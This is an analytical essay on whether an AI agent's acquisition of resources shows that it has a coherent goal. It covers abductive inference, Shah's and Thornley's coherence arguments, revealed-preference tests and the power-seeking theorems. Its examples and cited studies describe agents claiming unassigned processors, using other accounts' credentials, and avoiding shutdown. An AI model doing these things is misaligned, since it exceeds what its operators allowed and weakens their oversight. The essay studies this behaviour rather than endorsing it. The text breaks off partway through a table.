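# Inferring Coherent Goals from AI Agents' Resource Acquisition

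## What does it mean to infer a goal from resource acquisition?

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, moving files, spending a budget, and calling other programs. Some agents take more resources than the task needs. They claim extra computing power, use someone else's credentials, or start additional copies of themselves. People who see this often explain it by saying that the agent's goal is to maximize something and that it gathers resources because they help it do so.

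An agent with a lasting goal of its own would presumably keep gathering resources in later jobs, and it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to take them back. An agent that took the same resources because of a badly worded instruction would stop once somebody fixed the wording. Observers can agree on every recorded action and still disagree about whether the agent has such a goal. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes experts who accepted the same account of how an agent had broken into an AI company's systems but disagreed about whether to call it "rogue".

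### Ten jobs in a data center

In a hypothetical case, a company gives a software agent ten unrelated jobs in its data center, such as converting a video archive, reconciling invoices, and training a small image classifier. Each job comes with a fixed allotment of processors, but in nine of the ten jobs the agent also claims idle processors that nobody assigned to it. The logs show which processors it claimed and when, but not why.

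*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a test in which an agent has to submit a training job for graphics processors before a deadline. The agent can use its own account and officially request more capacity, or it can take a shortcut by submitting the job under a more privileged account that is not its own. The researchers record whether it takes the shortcut, and they note that their label for this describes only the type of action, not its cause. An agent might take the shortcut because it is useful, because the instructions were ambiguous, or because training left it with an association between such tasks and privileged accounts.

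### The vocabulary

*Resource acquisition* means gaining control of things useful for many ends, such as computing power, money, access rights or copies of oneself. Claiming the idle processors and accepting the assigned ones both qualify, so researchers looking for problematic behavior usually count only the excess. In *SysAdmin*, a test of AI agents as system administrators, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) estimate the minimum a task requires and flag anything beyond it, such as diverting computing time from other processes. That minimum is not always obvious, and they concede that the language models they use as judges face the same ambiguity about it as the agents do.

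Resources matter here because they are a form of *power*, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper, gives the example of money, which helps with many goals, and contrasts it with physical restraint, which makes most goals harder to reach.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For the video job it might assign 1 to "finished by noon", 0.4 to "finished by evening" and 0 to "not finished". An *expected utility maximizer* picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In symbols, it picks the action *a* for which

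EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

is largest, where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and *u*(*o*) is its utility. Suppose the assigned processors give an even chance of finishing by noon or by evening. Their expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Suppose that claiming the idle ones gives a 90% chance of finishing by noon and a 10% chance that an operator notices and cancels the job. That comes to 0.9, so the maximizer claims them. Raise the chance of cancellation to 40% and the figure falls to 0.6. Now the same maximizer, with the same utility function, leaves the idle processors alone.

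In this example, finishing the video is a *terminal goal*, which the agent wants for its own sake. Having more processors is an *instrumental goal*, which it wants as a means to something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals would find the same means useful. For example, an agent that cared only about invoices could also use the processors. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists self-preservation, information and resources among the usual candidates for such means, and treats all of them as ways of having power.

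A *coherent goal* is a stable set of preferences over outcomes in the world that guides an agent's choices consistently across situations. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives an example of preferences that are not coherent. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple will pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with the original fruit and less money.

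Two terms describe an agent's behavior without implying anything about its goals. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation it could meet, such as "claim idle processors whenever there are any". The ten jobs show the agent's policy in only ten situations. *Propensity* is how often a system does something when it could, as distinct from whether it is able to. If the agent claimed processors in nine of the ten jobs and none were idle during the other job, the right figure is nine out of nine, not 90%.

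Finally, *score-seeking* is trying to get a high mark from whatever grades the current task, regardless of the instructions or side effects. If the data center grades jobs by speed, a score-seeking agent has a reason to claim processors in almost every job. It doesn't have to care what happens to the videos, or what happens to the processors after the job is graded.

### The inference in premises

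The reasoning of an observer who reads the logs and concludes that the agent is a maximizer goes like this:

1. The agent gathers resources.
2. Expected utility maximizers gather resources.
3. Therefore, the agent is an expected utility maximizer.

Logicians call this form affirming the consequent: if X, then Y; Y; therefore X. It is invalid because the premises can be true and the conclusion false. OpenStax's *Types of Inferences* gives the example of a school district that closes its schools whenever more than three inches of snow fall. If the schools are closed today, it may have snowed that much, or they may have closed for another reason, such as a power outage.

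Changing the second premise to "*only* maximizers gather resources" would make the argument valid, but nobody should accept that premise, since bacteria also gather resources. Even the original premise holds at best as a tendency, as the maximizer who feared cancellation shows. The support for it also comes from assuming goals and deriving resource acquisition from them. Tarsney, for instance, assumes that his agents maximize expected utility, and calls this a substantive assumption, so his results cannot also be evidence that a given agent is a maximizer.

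An inference that commits this fallacy may still be reasonable. Doctors reason from symptoms to diseases in the same way. They are making an inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, in which you accept whichever available explanation would best account for the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example in which you come into the kitchen in the morning and find a plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton. You conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack. The evidence doesn't rule out a burglar who stopped to eat, but that explanation is contrived. The observer at the data center can reason the same way: the agent claimed extra processors in nine unrelated jobs, and a single goal that processors serve would explain this better than anything else, so the agent probably has such a goal.

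That is a much better argument, but it depends on the clause about other explanations. The best explanation anyone has thought of may still be a poor one, a problem the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". New information can also overturn the conclusion without casting doubt on the original evidence. If it turns out that all ten jobs started from a template with the line "use available capacity", the nine claims still happened, but they give little support for a goal.

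*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares current research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that humans did not intend, with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on an informal, "know-it-when-you-see-it" criterion. They did not specify what they would expect to see if a more mundane explanation were true, so they had nothing to compare their observations with.

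The *likelihood ratio* quantifies that comparison by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under a rival. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau show why the rival matters in Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, which disputes the mathematician George Polya's rule that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. Suppose that trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays, and that they run every 15 minutes today. If they do so every day of the week, the observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to think that today is Monday.

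Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two rival hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the agent has a coherent goal and not merely a habit, picked up in training, of claiming whatever is idle. If the habit would produce nine claims in ten jobs just as often as the goal would, the odds stay at 1 to 20. If the goal makes that record three times as probable, they rise to 3 to 20, a probability of about 13%. The variety of the jobs doesn't favor the goal, because the habit would also carry over from one job to the next.

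### Four claims in one word

There is a second difficulty, in the conclusion itself. "The agent is maximizing something" can mean at least four things:

1. The agent's behavior fits some utility function.
2. The agent pursues some outcome in the job at hand.
3. The agent has one coherent goal across jobs.
4. That goal is long-range and open-ended, so that no amount of success completes it.

People move from saying that a utility function fits an agent's behavior to saying that the agent has a goal without noticing, and the word "maximizer" makes this easy. As AI Impacts points out, some utility function rates whatever the agent did above everything it might have done instead. A utility function would therefore also fit an agent that had never touched an idle processor.

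Some systems really do pursue an outcome in the job at hand, and others do not. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) offers a workable standard for this, which Carlsmith calls agentic planning. The system must have objectives, use some model of how the world works to plan how to reach them, and carry out those plans. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game and uses it to choose moves, meets this standard, but thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. The standard does not require that the system be usefully describable as maximizing expected utility, or that its objectives be long-term or constant across circumstances. The system may plan only when given a task and have no objectives between tasks. So the data center agent could have carefully planned each of its nine claims for the sake of that job, without having any goal that outlasted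 the job.

Motivations can be narrower still. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses "motivation" for any pattern in a model that favors actions expected to lead to a particular result, even one as small as a closing bracket in a piece of code. An AI can have any number of such motivations without having a coherent long-term goal.

For a goal to be coherent, the same preferences must explain the agent's choices in the video job, the invoice job and all the others. But a coherent goal need not be open-ended. Suppose the agent wants no job in the data center to wait longer than an hour. It would claim processors when the queue was long, whatever the jobs were about, and stop when the queue was short. An agent that wanted as many computations as possible to take place, ever, would always have a use for one more processor, but over a busy week its logs could be identical to the first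 agent's.

The difference shows up when circumstances change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that an AI seeking long-term power would act differently in deployment from one that wants to score well on the current task. It also notes that people often fail to distinguish cheating on a task from the motives behind it. The same criticism applies to resource acquisition.

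### Three things that grow

Growth is about the most visible form of resource acquisition, and it occurs in things about which the four claims come out quite differently.

A bacterial colony in a dish takes up sugar, divides and spreads until the sugar runs out. The cells sense nutrients and swim toward them, but they don't use a model of the dish to make plans. Carlsmith says pathogens are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, but still lack the relevant kind of agency. The colony might qualify under a looser standard. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, and one could argue that bacteria do this, with more bacteria as the favored outcome. But loose standards tend to include fires too, a counterexample Carlsmith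 credits to Grace. Under either standard, the colony's growth has no built-in stopping point, but that isn't evidence about whether the colony has an open-ended goal.

A tumor looks more cunning. It induces the body to grow new blood vessels toward it and takes sugar that other tissue could have used. It does this because cell lineages within the tumor compete, and those that divide faster and secure more blood leave more descendants. The growth often kills the patient, and the tumor with them, whereas something that wanted to keep growing and understood its position would have spared its host.

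People inside a growing company make plans and carry them out, so somebody is certainly pursuing outcomes, but the company itself may not have one coherent goal. AI Impacts imagines a firm that cycles through three chief executives who evaluate everything differently, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its central business the next. Such a firm could well grow anyway in a booming market. A second firm might have a founder who wants every customer on earth, which would make all four claims true of it, and a third might mean to expand only until it can serve its own town. An investor looking at a chart of their first five years of hiring could not tell which firm was which, and the data center's operators have the same problem with the processor logs.

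## Does it mean anything that a utility function fits the behavior?

A utility function fits the data center agent's logs, as some utility function does for any behavior. The proof is a few lines long.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the proof in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, an essay against the idea that a machine must have goals merely because it is intelligent. Let a history *h* be everything that has happened up to some moment, including the agent's own past actions. Let π be the agent's policy, so that π(*h*) is the action it takes after *h*. Now define

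U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent acts *T* times and its total utility is the sum of the utilities of its actions. No action has utility above 1, so no policy can total more than *T*. Every action π takes has utility 1, whatever happens in the world, so π totals exactly *T* and maximizes expected utility. Any policy that might at some point act differently from π has an expected total below *T*.

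If *T* were not fixed, a wrong action might lengthen the run and let the agent collect more 1s. You can avoid this by giving utility 1 to any complete run in which every action matches π, and 0 to all other runs.

Suppose all ten jobs had idle processors and the agent claimed them in every job but the seventh. A utility function that assigns 1 to claiming them in the other nine jobs and 1 to leaving them alone in the seventh gives the agent ten out of ten. An agent that always left them alone would also score ten out of ten on a function fitted to its behavior. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records of claiming and not claiming, and each has a function that fits it perfectly. Some utility function is therefore certain to fit whether or not the agent has a goal, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

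The function doesn't help predict what the agent will do in the eleventh job either. A function that rewards claiming processors in that job can fit the first ten jobs, and so can one that rewards leaving them alone. To pick between them, you would already have to know what the agent is going to do.

Shah also applies the construction to a robot that just twitches. Suppose a random number generator drives its motors, and the history includes the numbers drawn. The robot then maximizes a function that assigns 1 to each twitch it makes. This doesn't mean the robot wants to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to guard its battery, but Shah's robot has none. If somebody unplugs it, it lies still, and the function can assign 1 to that too.

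### What the theorems establish

If everything maximizes something, the best-known theorem about expected utility may look empty. It has content because it is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences match the expected values of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

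- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

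Under the theorem, the utilities describe the agent's preferences between gambles. In the video job, finishing by noon had utility 1, finishing by evening 0.4 and not finishing 0. An agent with these utilities is indifferent between a certain evening finish and a gamble with a 40% chance of noon and a 60% chance of not finishing. If the gamble offers only a 35% chance of noon, the agent prefers the certain evening finish. If a coin toss then decides whether the job is cancelled, whichever option the agent picks, the expected utilities fall to 0.2 for the evening option and 0.175 for the gamble, so the agent must still prefer the evening option. An agent that switched would violate Independence, and no utility function over these three outcomes would fit its preferences.

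Testing this requires the agent's answers about many lotteries, including ones it never faces. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against the four axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a review of the wider literature, reports widespread violations, though fewer by models that reason more before they answer. The data center logs contain only actions, so they don't provide these answers.

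The theorem also gives no reason to think that an agent's preferences will satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide one. According to these arguments, an agent that violates an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards, like the person who paid to swap fruit in a circle. A capable agent would presumably avoid such trades.

Whether a trade is a loss depends on what the agent wants. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if it cares only about which city it is in, but not if it wanted to make the round trip.

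Ngo distinguishes preferences over states of the world at a moment from preferences over whole trajectories, or how events unfold from beginning to end. If the agent may care about trajectories, no choices can be incoherent, for the reason in Shah's proof. Counting only preferences over states would exclude some reasonable goals. For example, somebody might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, and the state of the world at any one moment wouldn't show whether she had succeeded. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, since it is now older and remembers the trip. Ngo later lost confidence that his two definitions were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

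Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) raises a different objection. Many writers on AI risk have cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way.) Thornley checks the cited theorems and finds that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments connect dominated strategies to expected utility maximization only with further assumptions about how the agent trades.

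Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. It probably wouldn't, so you have what he calls a preferential gap, which Completeness rules out.

There is a money pump for this case. You start with the egg plus a dollar and swap it for the album, since you don't prefer either. For the same reason, you then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves you a dollar poorer. Thornley's answer is to never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. You gave up the egg plus a dollar, so you refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

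Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump for Completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan for them, the rule also never makes it act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal version of the same idea by Petersen. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives the most thorough set of money-pump arguments, but it uses Completeness to derive the other three axioms, so those arguments are also weaker without it. Some readers complained that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too strictly, which may be fair, but the egg and album examples don't depend on that definition.

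Thornley's conclusion that such an agent can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is compatible with Shah's proof that everything can, because Thornley considers utility functions of possessions and Shah considers utility functions of histories. Offered the album or the bare egg, Thornley's agent may take the egg on one occasion and refuse it on another, depending on what it gave up earlier. A function of histories can fit both choices, but a function of possessions alone can't represent the agent's preferences, because it would have to rank one item above the other or make them exactly equal.

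### A test that behavior can fail

Economists ran into this problem long ago when they asked whether shoppers maximize utility. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) starts with a function even less restrictive than Shah's, which gives every bundle of goods the same utility, so any list of purchases maximizes it. To get a claim that could be false, economists require that utility depend only on the goods the shopper ends up with, and that having more goods give more utility.

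Suppose an agent has 5 credits a day to rent processor time and storage. On Monday an hour of processor time costs 1 credit and a unit of storage costs 2, and the agent rents 1 hour and 2 units. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it rents 2 hours and 1 unit.

| | Prices | Bundle rented | Its cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

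On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's bundle, (2, 1), with a credit to spare. For 4.9 credits it could have bought (2.3, 1.3), which has more of both goods. If it was maximizing a utility function that increases with both goods, its choice of (1, 2) implies U(1, 2) ≥ U(2.3, 1.3) > U(2, 1). By the same reasoning, Tuesday's choice implies U(2, 1) > U(1, 2). These contradict each other, so no increasing utility function over bundles fits both choices. Shah's function still fits because it can assign the highest utility to a different bundle each day, but the restriction excludes functions that depend on the date.

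The general rule is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. When an agent buys one bundle although another cost no more, it reveals that it finds the first at least as good. If the other cost less, the preference is strict. GARP forbids any chain of these preferences that leads back to its starting point and includes a strict one. The two rentals violate GARP because they form such a chain of length two.

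The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all there is to test. Take any finite list of purchases at positive prices. Afriat's theorem is that the list satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it, in the sense that each bundle purchased has at least as much utility as every other bundle the agent could have afforded. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units don't become more valuable as they pile up.) Both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that

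*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ **p**ₜ · (**x**ₛ − **x**ₜ) for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

where **p**ₜ is the list of prices and **x**ₜ the bundle. A computer can check this quickly. The numbers also yield a function that fits: U(**x**) is the smallest value, over all purchases *t*, of *u*ₜ + λₜ **p**ₜ · (**x** − **x**ₜ).

Suppose the agent had instead rented more of whichever resource was cheaper, choosing (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Tuesday, on a budget of 4 credits a day. Each day the other bundle would have cost 5, so neither choice reveals a preference between the two, and GARP holds. Setting both *u*'s to 0 and both λ's to 1 gives, apart from a constant, U(*x*, *y*) = min(*x* + 2*y*, 2*x* + *y*). But U(*x*, *y*) = *xy* fits the same rentals perfectly, and the two functions rank other bundles differently. The first rates five hours with no storage above one unit of each (5 to 3), while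 the second rates it below (0 to 1). Two purchases can therefore show that a sensible utility function exists without showing which one it is, though more purchases at other prices would narrow the choice.

### What the test would need from an agent's logs

The test requires a price and a quantity for every good at every choice, but the data center logs record only the processors claimed. Besides money, a price can be time spent waiting, memory given up, or a higher risk that an operator cancels the job. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) discusses a proof by the economist Hal Varian that if all the prices of one good are missing, they can always be filled in so that the data pass. Knowing the prices doesn't help if the price of idle processors is really zero, because every agent that likes processors at all would claim all of them, and its claims wouldn't show what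 it would give up for them.

The prices must also vary. If they stay the same all week and the agent always spends its whole budget, it can't violate GARP, whatever it buys. Even when they do vary, an agent may pass by luck. Crawford and De Rock describe a common check, due to Bronars, that calculates how often random choices would fail. With the prices from the table and 5 credits a day, an agent that picked a random point on each day's budget line would break GARP only one time in nine. A perfect maximizer of an increasing function always passes and the random agent passes eight times in nine, so a pass favors the maximizer by a likelihood ratio of only 9/8, which is very weak evidence. A record with many crossing budgets could provide much stronger evidence.

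It also has to be clear whose choices are being tested. Crawford and De Rock note that a household's spending may not fit any single utility function even though each member has one. The same problem could arise if a data center agent starts copies of itself, or if its developer replaces the underlying model halfway through the week. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets, while tests on language models use the prompt in place of the budget. The results of these tests vary with the prompt, model, version and domain. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, and counting it as a failure if rewording a problem produces inconsistent choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds a check on labels, which is that a model indifferent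 between two options should choose each with equal probability, wherever they appear in the list.

In a 2023 study that Andrews describes, Chen and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-3.5, giving it budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. They measured its consistency with an efficiency index, which is 1 for choices that satisfy GARP and falls as the agent wastes more of its budget. The agent in the table would score 0.8. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in every area, better than human subjects in comparable experiments. However, the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and a later study found that giving models expert personas made them considerably less consistent.

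It would be odd to conclude that GPT-3.5 had a lasting desire for food. Andrews, who wants to use such tests in training, states that coherence does not limit what the objective can be. An agent that bought processors with perfect consistency might want as many as possible, or just enough to finish each job at the lowest cost. Passing such a test would be evidence of orderly choices, which Shah's function does not provide, but it would not distinguish between these aims.

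### Looking for preferences inside the agent

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's proof but thought it missed the important question of whether treating a system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. You could predict the twitching robot with a program that models the whole world and searches for the actions that the robot's peculiar utility function rewards. A program that just prints "it twitches again" would be far shorter and no less accurate. But you can predict a chess program better by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code by hand. Fernandez counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior works by treating it as a maximizer.

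Shah replied that this is partly a fact about the observer. Many people have no better way to model their laptop than to suppose it wants something, but they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Measuring the program's length instead of the observer's convenience avoids some of that difficulty, but it doesn't help the observer at the data center. "Claim idle processors whenever there are any" is a very short program, and it matches the agent's behavior in nine of the ten jobs without including a goal. By Fernandez's criterion, a goal would be the better explanation if the agent obtained processors in a different way each time, and listing those ways took longer than stating their purpose. For example, the agent might ask an operator in one job and reschedule its own work in another.

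Grace objects that Shah's argument is about logic when the interesting question is about probability. Even if coherence rules out no behavior, it may still make some behavior more likely. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. She thinks coherence depends on the preferences the agent actually has.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. Shah's construction still gives a utility function that fits this behavior, since the assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence. But suppose the assistant really has three preferences, for having a membership, for having a better one and for saving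 money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money it would prefer to keep, so it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors would have an advantage over it. Grace calls this a force toward coherence. She expects it usually to make agents more goal-directed too, because an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it achieves little.

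Grace doesn't know how strong the force is, and notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply to something that has no preferences to begin with. In the discussion under her essay, she and Shah agreed on a good deal. He accepted that an agent with weak, conflicting goals might be pushed toward pursuing some of them consistently. But he doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals.

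In the data center case, Grace's argument affects the starting odds. If training and competition tend to produce coherent agents, an observer should start with odds higher than 1 to 20. But the nine claims don't become stronger evidence, because a habit would still produce them just as often. An agent could also become perfectly coherent about keeping every job's wait under an hour.

Ngo replies that if coherence depends on an agent's real preferences and not on its behavior, as Grace says, then she has to explain what those preferences are. In a footnote, she describes them as a tendency to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again behavior. Ngo compares utility to a video game character's health points. You could prove theorems about health points, such as that it is always good to have more, and they obviously have something to do with health. But a doctor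 who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not get far, because nothing in a liver corresponds to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought a theory of health points would still be a great help in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but still did not think it would help anyone build a liver.

I think Ngo's view is more convincing on this question. "The agent is really a maximizer" is meant to explain why the agent claims processors, so it has to refer to something in the agent that explains this behavior. Grace's example of two conflicting motives in one assistant illustrates what that could be but doesn't yet give us a way to find it.

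### Does simplicity rescue the inference?

Shah's function is contrived because it has to list what the agent does after every possible history, while "more processors are better" takes four words. A natural response is to allow only simple utility functions, or at least prefer them, as scientists prefer simple theories.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is not enough. They studied machines that learn what humans want by watching them, but their proof doesn't depend on the agent being human. They split an agent into a reward function R, which serves as the utility function, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π = *p*(R), and wants to recover R.

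Without assumptions about the planner, this is hopeless. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the entire policy from the start. The data center agent's policy could come from any of these pairs:

| What the agent wants | How it turns wants into actions |
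|---|---|
| More processors | Picks the action that best serves what it wants |
| Fewer processors | Picks the action that worst serves what it wants |
| Nothing at all | Claims idle processors regardless |
| Whatever action its policy prescribes (Shah's function) | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

A preference for simplicity does little to rule out the agent that wants nothing or the agent with Shah's function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the simplest pair that fits the policy, running the planner on the reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into either of these degenerate pairs. They are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair. Shah's function looked long because it contains the policy, but every explanation of the policy has to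 contain it in some form.

If an agent keeps acquiring processors, a utility function that favors fewer processors can fit its behavior as well as one that favors more. Adding one minus sign to the reward function and another inside the planner leaves the behavior unchanged, because the two cancel. The program is barely longer, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent likes processors or hates them and is extremely bad at avoiding them.

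A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language without being able to define "reasonable" precisely. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept for a human's behavior is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify all our biases. That may not apply to a chess program, whose play probably has no shorter description than a search for winning moves, though even there the version with two minus signs is nearly as short.

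Simplicity becomes useful once you fix the planner. If you assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, you can rule out the pair with the two minus signs, and simplicity favors "more processors are better" over a long list of histories and actions. But this assumes that the agent is a maximizer, which is what the observer at the data center was trying to find out.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and point out that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what other people want. If a hotel guest takes the soap on nine visits out of ten, we don't conclude that he dislikes soap and chooses badly, because we know a lot about people. An observer of a software agent needs some other support for the assumption, such as knowledge of how the agent works. Shah accepts that an agent known to maximize an explicitly represented utility function would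 probably be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down is likely to be fairly simple. The language models inside today's agents don't come with an explicit utility function.

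## Does the instrumental convergence argument run backwards?

The usual argument linking maximizers to resources starts from the maximizer. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that goal-seeking systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess-playing robot. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because more of these help with almost any goal, including chess. The argument applies whether the robot runs on neural networks or theorem provers. But Omohundro begins by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal, so he assumes the goal and then infers the resource acquisition from it.

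In *The superintelligent will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in the same direction. If agents are intelligent enough and have any of a wide range of final goals, they will pursue similar intermediate goals, because they have instrumental reasons to do so.

The observer at the data center wants to reason in the opposite direction, inferring the goal from the resources. This requires comparing the probability that an agent with a goal gathers resources with the probability that an agent without one does. Omohundro and Bostrom address only the first probability, and only with phrases such as "almost all goals", which later mathematical work made more precise.

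### A fork with four outcomes

Suppose an agent can go left to outcome A, or right to a room where it picks B, C or D. The agent cares only about which outcome it reaches, and it always gets the one it values most. You know nothing about its values, so you draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so three quarters of such agents go right. None of them needs to care about having options, since an agent that values C most, for example, goes right because C is there.

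*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner, Shah and three others, generalizes this example to finite Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states, with finitely many actions available in each. Every action leads to a next state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy maximizes discounted reward.

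The authors define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over many possible reward functions. Let V\*(*s*, γ) be the most discounted reward an agent with reward function R can expect from state *s*. Then

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for being where the agent already is, which it can't change. The factor in front turns a total over time into an average per step. If the rewards in the fork are uniform between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. The room on the right has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the best of three draws.

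The theorem doesn't need random rewards, however. We can start with any reward function and list every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the rewards in the fork are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 shuffles. A gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the outcomes on the right gets it in the other eighteen. In the theorem, "most" reward functions favor an action if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffles favor that action as favor the alternative.

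In the proof, whenever a shuffle makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right the best choice. Two different shuffles never turn into the same one this way, so at least as many shuffles favor right as favor left. The same argument works in larger environments whenever the futures on the right contain a copy of the futures on the left, with the states relabeled, and any overlap between the two sides doesn't interfere with the swap. So for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two such sets of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Most of them also make it optimal to keep Pac-Man alive, although few resemble the game's own scoring.

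The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that optimal agents accumulate resources if they care about the distant future. The optimal action also doesn't always lead to more power. In one example, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, and another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first state has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second action is optimal two times out of three, because the first action is a detour for an agent whose favorite final state can be reached either way.

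### Reading the fork backwards

Now suppose you see an agent go right and don't know what kind of agent it is. It might be an optimizer with unknown rewards, it might have flipped a coin, or it might follow the fixed rule "go right" with no interest in any outcome.

| Kind of agent | Probability of going right | Likelihood ratio for the optimizer against this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 3/4 | |
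| Coin-flipper | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Follower of the rule "go right" | 1 | 0.75 |

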